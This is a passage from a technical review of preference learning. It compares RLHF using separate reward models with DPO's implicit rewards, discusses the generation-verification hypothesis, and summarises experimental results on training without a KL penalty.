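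Finally, reward models might generalise better than policies. Swamy and colleagues compared a separate reward model with two implicit ones, which used the policy's log-probability either alone or relative to a reference. The separate model predicted held-out human choices best, and the implicit model with a reference did worst. The order was the same when each model picked the best of many new summaries. This confirms that the separate reward model ranks summaries better but doesn't explain why, since all three models started from the same network and learned from the same pairs.

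### A simple judge and a complicated writer

Swamy and colleagues propose that sampling helps because judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. For example, if a prompt asks for two primes whose product is 8,633, checking an answer only requires multiplication, but writing one requires choosing a first digit that can still lead to a correct answer.

In the simplest version of the theory, the score that an optimal policy gives to its next token is

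Q(prefix, token) = log Σ exp(r(y))

where the sum runs over every response y that begins with that prefix and token. A reward model only has to represent r, but the policy has to represent Q, which summarises everything that could follow. Anyone who has Q can read off the policy immediately, while getting from r to Q means solving a reinforcement-learning problem. Because DPO's implicit reward is built from next-token probabilities, fitting it amounts to learning the harder object directly.

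The generation-verification hypothesis is that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. It also assumes that large networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. If so, reward modelling finds a simple reward function, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward function, whereas offline training searches among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that an offline method restricted to the smaller set would find the same policy as RLHF, if the network can represent the policies involved. But they know no practical way to impose the restriction except by training a reward model and optimising the policy against it.

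*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* gives a mathematical example in which each response has two tokens. The reward for the first token depends on only k of d features, but the optimal policy's choice of that token depends on many more. With n labels, the reward model's squared error can fall to about k·log(d)/n, while DPO's is at least about d/n. If k is 50 and d is 1,000, these are about 345/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants.

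This advantage may not hold in practice, because the lower bound for DPO requires about d² labels, or a million in this case, and the reward model's better rate requires a method that is hard to compute. The practical method has a weaker guarantee of √(k·log(d)/n), which is 0.019 at a million labels, compared with 0.001 for DPO. Still, in the paper's experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and 1,000 to 9,000 safety labels, ordinary reward models predicted preferences better than DPO when labels were scarce.

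### Does summarisation support the hypothesis?

Swamy and colleagues looked for signs that judging summaries is easy. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a larger one did no better. This suggests that judging summaries doesn't require a large network, but the experiment didn't measure how large a network is needed to write them.

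They then tried to remove the difference in difficulty between writing and judging, which should also remove the advantage of online training. In one test, the model wrote two-word summaries. With so few tokens to plan, writing should be barely harder than judging. Adding an online round after offline DPO raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point.

In the other test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears, in order, in the model's summary. A judge has to know the reference summary, and a writer who knew it could copy it. Online DPO didn't improve the policy, but a second pass of offline DPO improved it a little, so the policy could still improve.

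The hypothesis predicted both results in advance, which supports it, but other explanations predict them too. There are far fewer possible responses when summaries are two words long, so the data cover them better and the policy can drift less. In the ROUGE test, the reward model's labels may have been poor, because a model can hardly learn to predict overlap with a text it can't see.

The gap also stays constant at 10 to 12 points, but if reward models need fewer labels than policies, it should eventually shrink as labels accumulate. Swamy and colleagues reply that TL;DR may have far too few labels for this to show. That is possible, but if so, the experiment couldn't have refuted the hypothesis.

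These experiments all used one kind of task, one family of older models and, for most results, GPT-4o as the judge. They make the hypothesis plausible for summarisation. Swamy and colleagues predict a larger gap for longer tasks, such as extended conversations or work by agents, but don't test this prediction.

### A challenge from implicit reward models

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of this account. They prove that an implicit reward can separate right answers from wrong ones without the policy learning to produce right answers. The policy can give every right answer a reward at least δ above every wrong one while raising the total probability of right answers by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference gives a right answer once in 10^12 attempts, the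 policy might still give one only once in 45 million. The RLHF target for a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones also raises the total probability of right answers by at most this factor.

One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on pairs of valid and invalid routes couldn't write a single valid route, even though its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model.

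Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. Updating a separate reward model's final layer changes the rewards of other responses according to how similar their internal representations are to that of the training response, and these representations largely reflect meaning. With an implicit reward, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share, so raising the reward of one response can lower that of a paraphrase. In a simple test with statements of agreement and disagreement, both types of model learned the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate models stayed at 100% accuracy, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%.

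The next table gives average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics data | 98.8% | 51.5% |
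| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

A policy's new responses to familiar prompts usually resemble the old ones in meaning but differ in wording, and separate reward models do better with this kind of change. They did worse when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code.

Sampling may also help because two networks can learn different things from the same labels. By scoring the policy's new responses, the reward model can teach the policy things it would have missed or even learned in reverse, without creating any information about human preferences. Razin and colleagues show that a generation-verification gap doesn't explain why separate reward models are more accurate, but they accept that it may still help explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO.

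### Training with no KL penalty

Some reasoning recipes drop the KL penalty. *Learning When to Think* (2026), for example, sets β to zero to teach a model when to answer quickly or stop reasoning early. The starting model rarely does either, so penalising departures from it would make these behaviours harder to find. Without the penalty, there is no reverse KL to estimate, so the KL argument for sampling no longer applies.

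The policy still has to generate responses because the expected reward is an average over them. Even without its KL term and its limit on updates, the GRPO objective in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) is an average over responses from a recent version of the policy. Responses from a much older version would be a poor substitute. Suppose the starting model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the current policy solves it half the time. Eight stored responses from the starting model would have a 0.8% chance of including a solution, compared with 99.6% for eight responses from the current policy.

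Evidence on whether to drop the KL penalty is mixed. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing it from GRPO raised the average accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 53.4% to 54.0%. When the paper's own reward was added, removing the penalty lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 53.3%. *APO* (2025) trained a model that handles both text and images and found that it learned faster without the penalty, but its reasoning later declined and it did worse on general benchmarks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained a reasoning model with a KL term in the loss and notes that a policy can still move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps.

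Some KL penalties keep the policy close to the version that just generated the samples, rather than to a fixed reference model, so that several updates can safely reuse one batch. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without this kind of penalty when the only reward came at the end of a task.

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested fresh samples with an even simpler loss. The model wrote eight responses per question and learned by supervised fine-tuning on those that were correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens. One version drew new responses from the current policy throughout 50 training steps, while the other used a fixed dataset built with the same filter and number of questions. Fresh responses gave better results for a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The paper concludes that on-policy data matter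 more than the choice of objective.

Neither version had a KL penalty or a negative gradient, so these can't explain the difference between them. However, the data-processing puzzle doesn't arise here in the same form, because checking each new response against a known answer adds new information about that response. The fresh version may also have had more responses to learn from, since an improving policy writes more that pass the filter.
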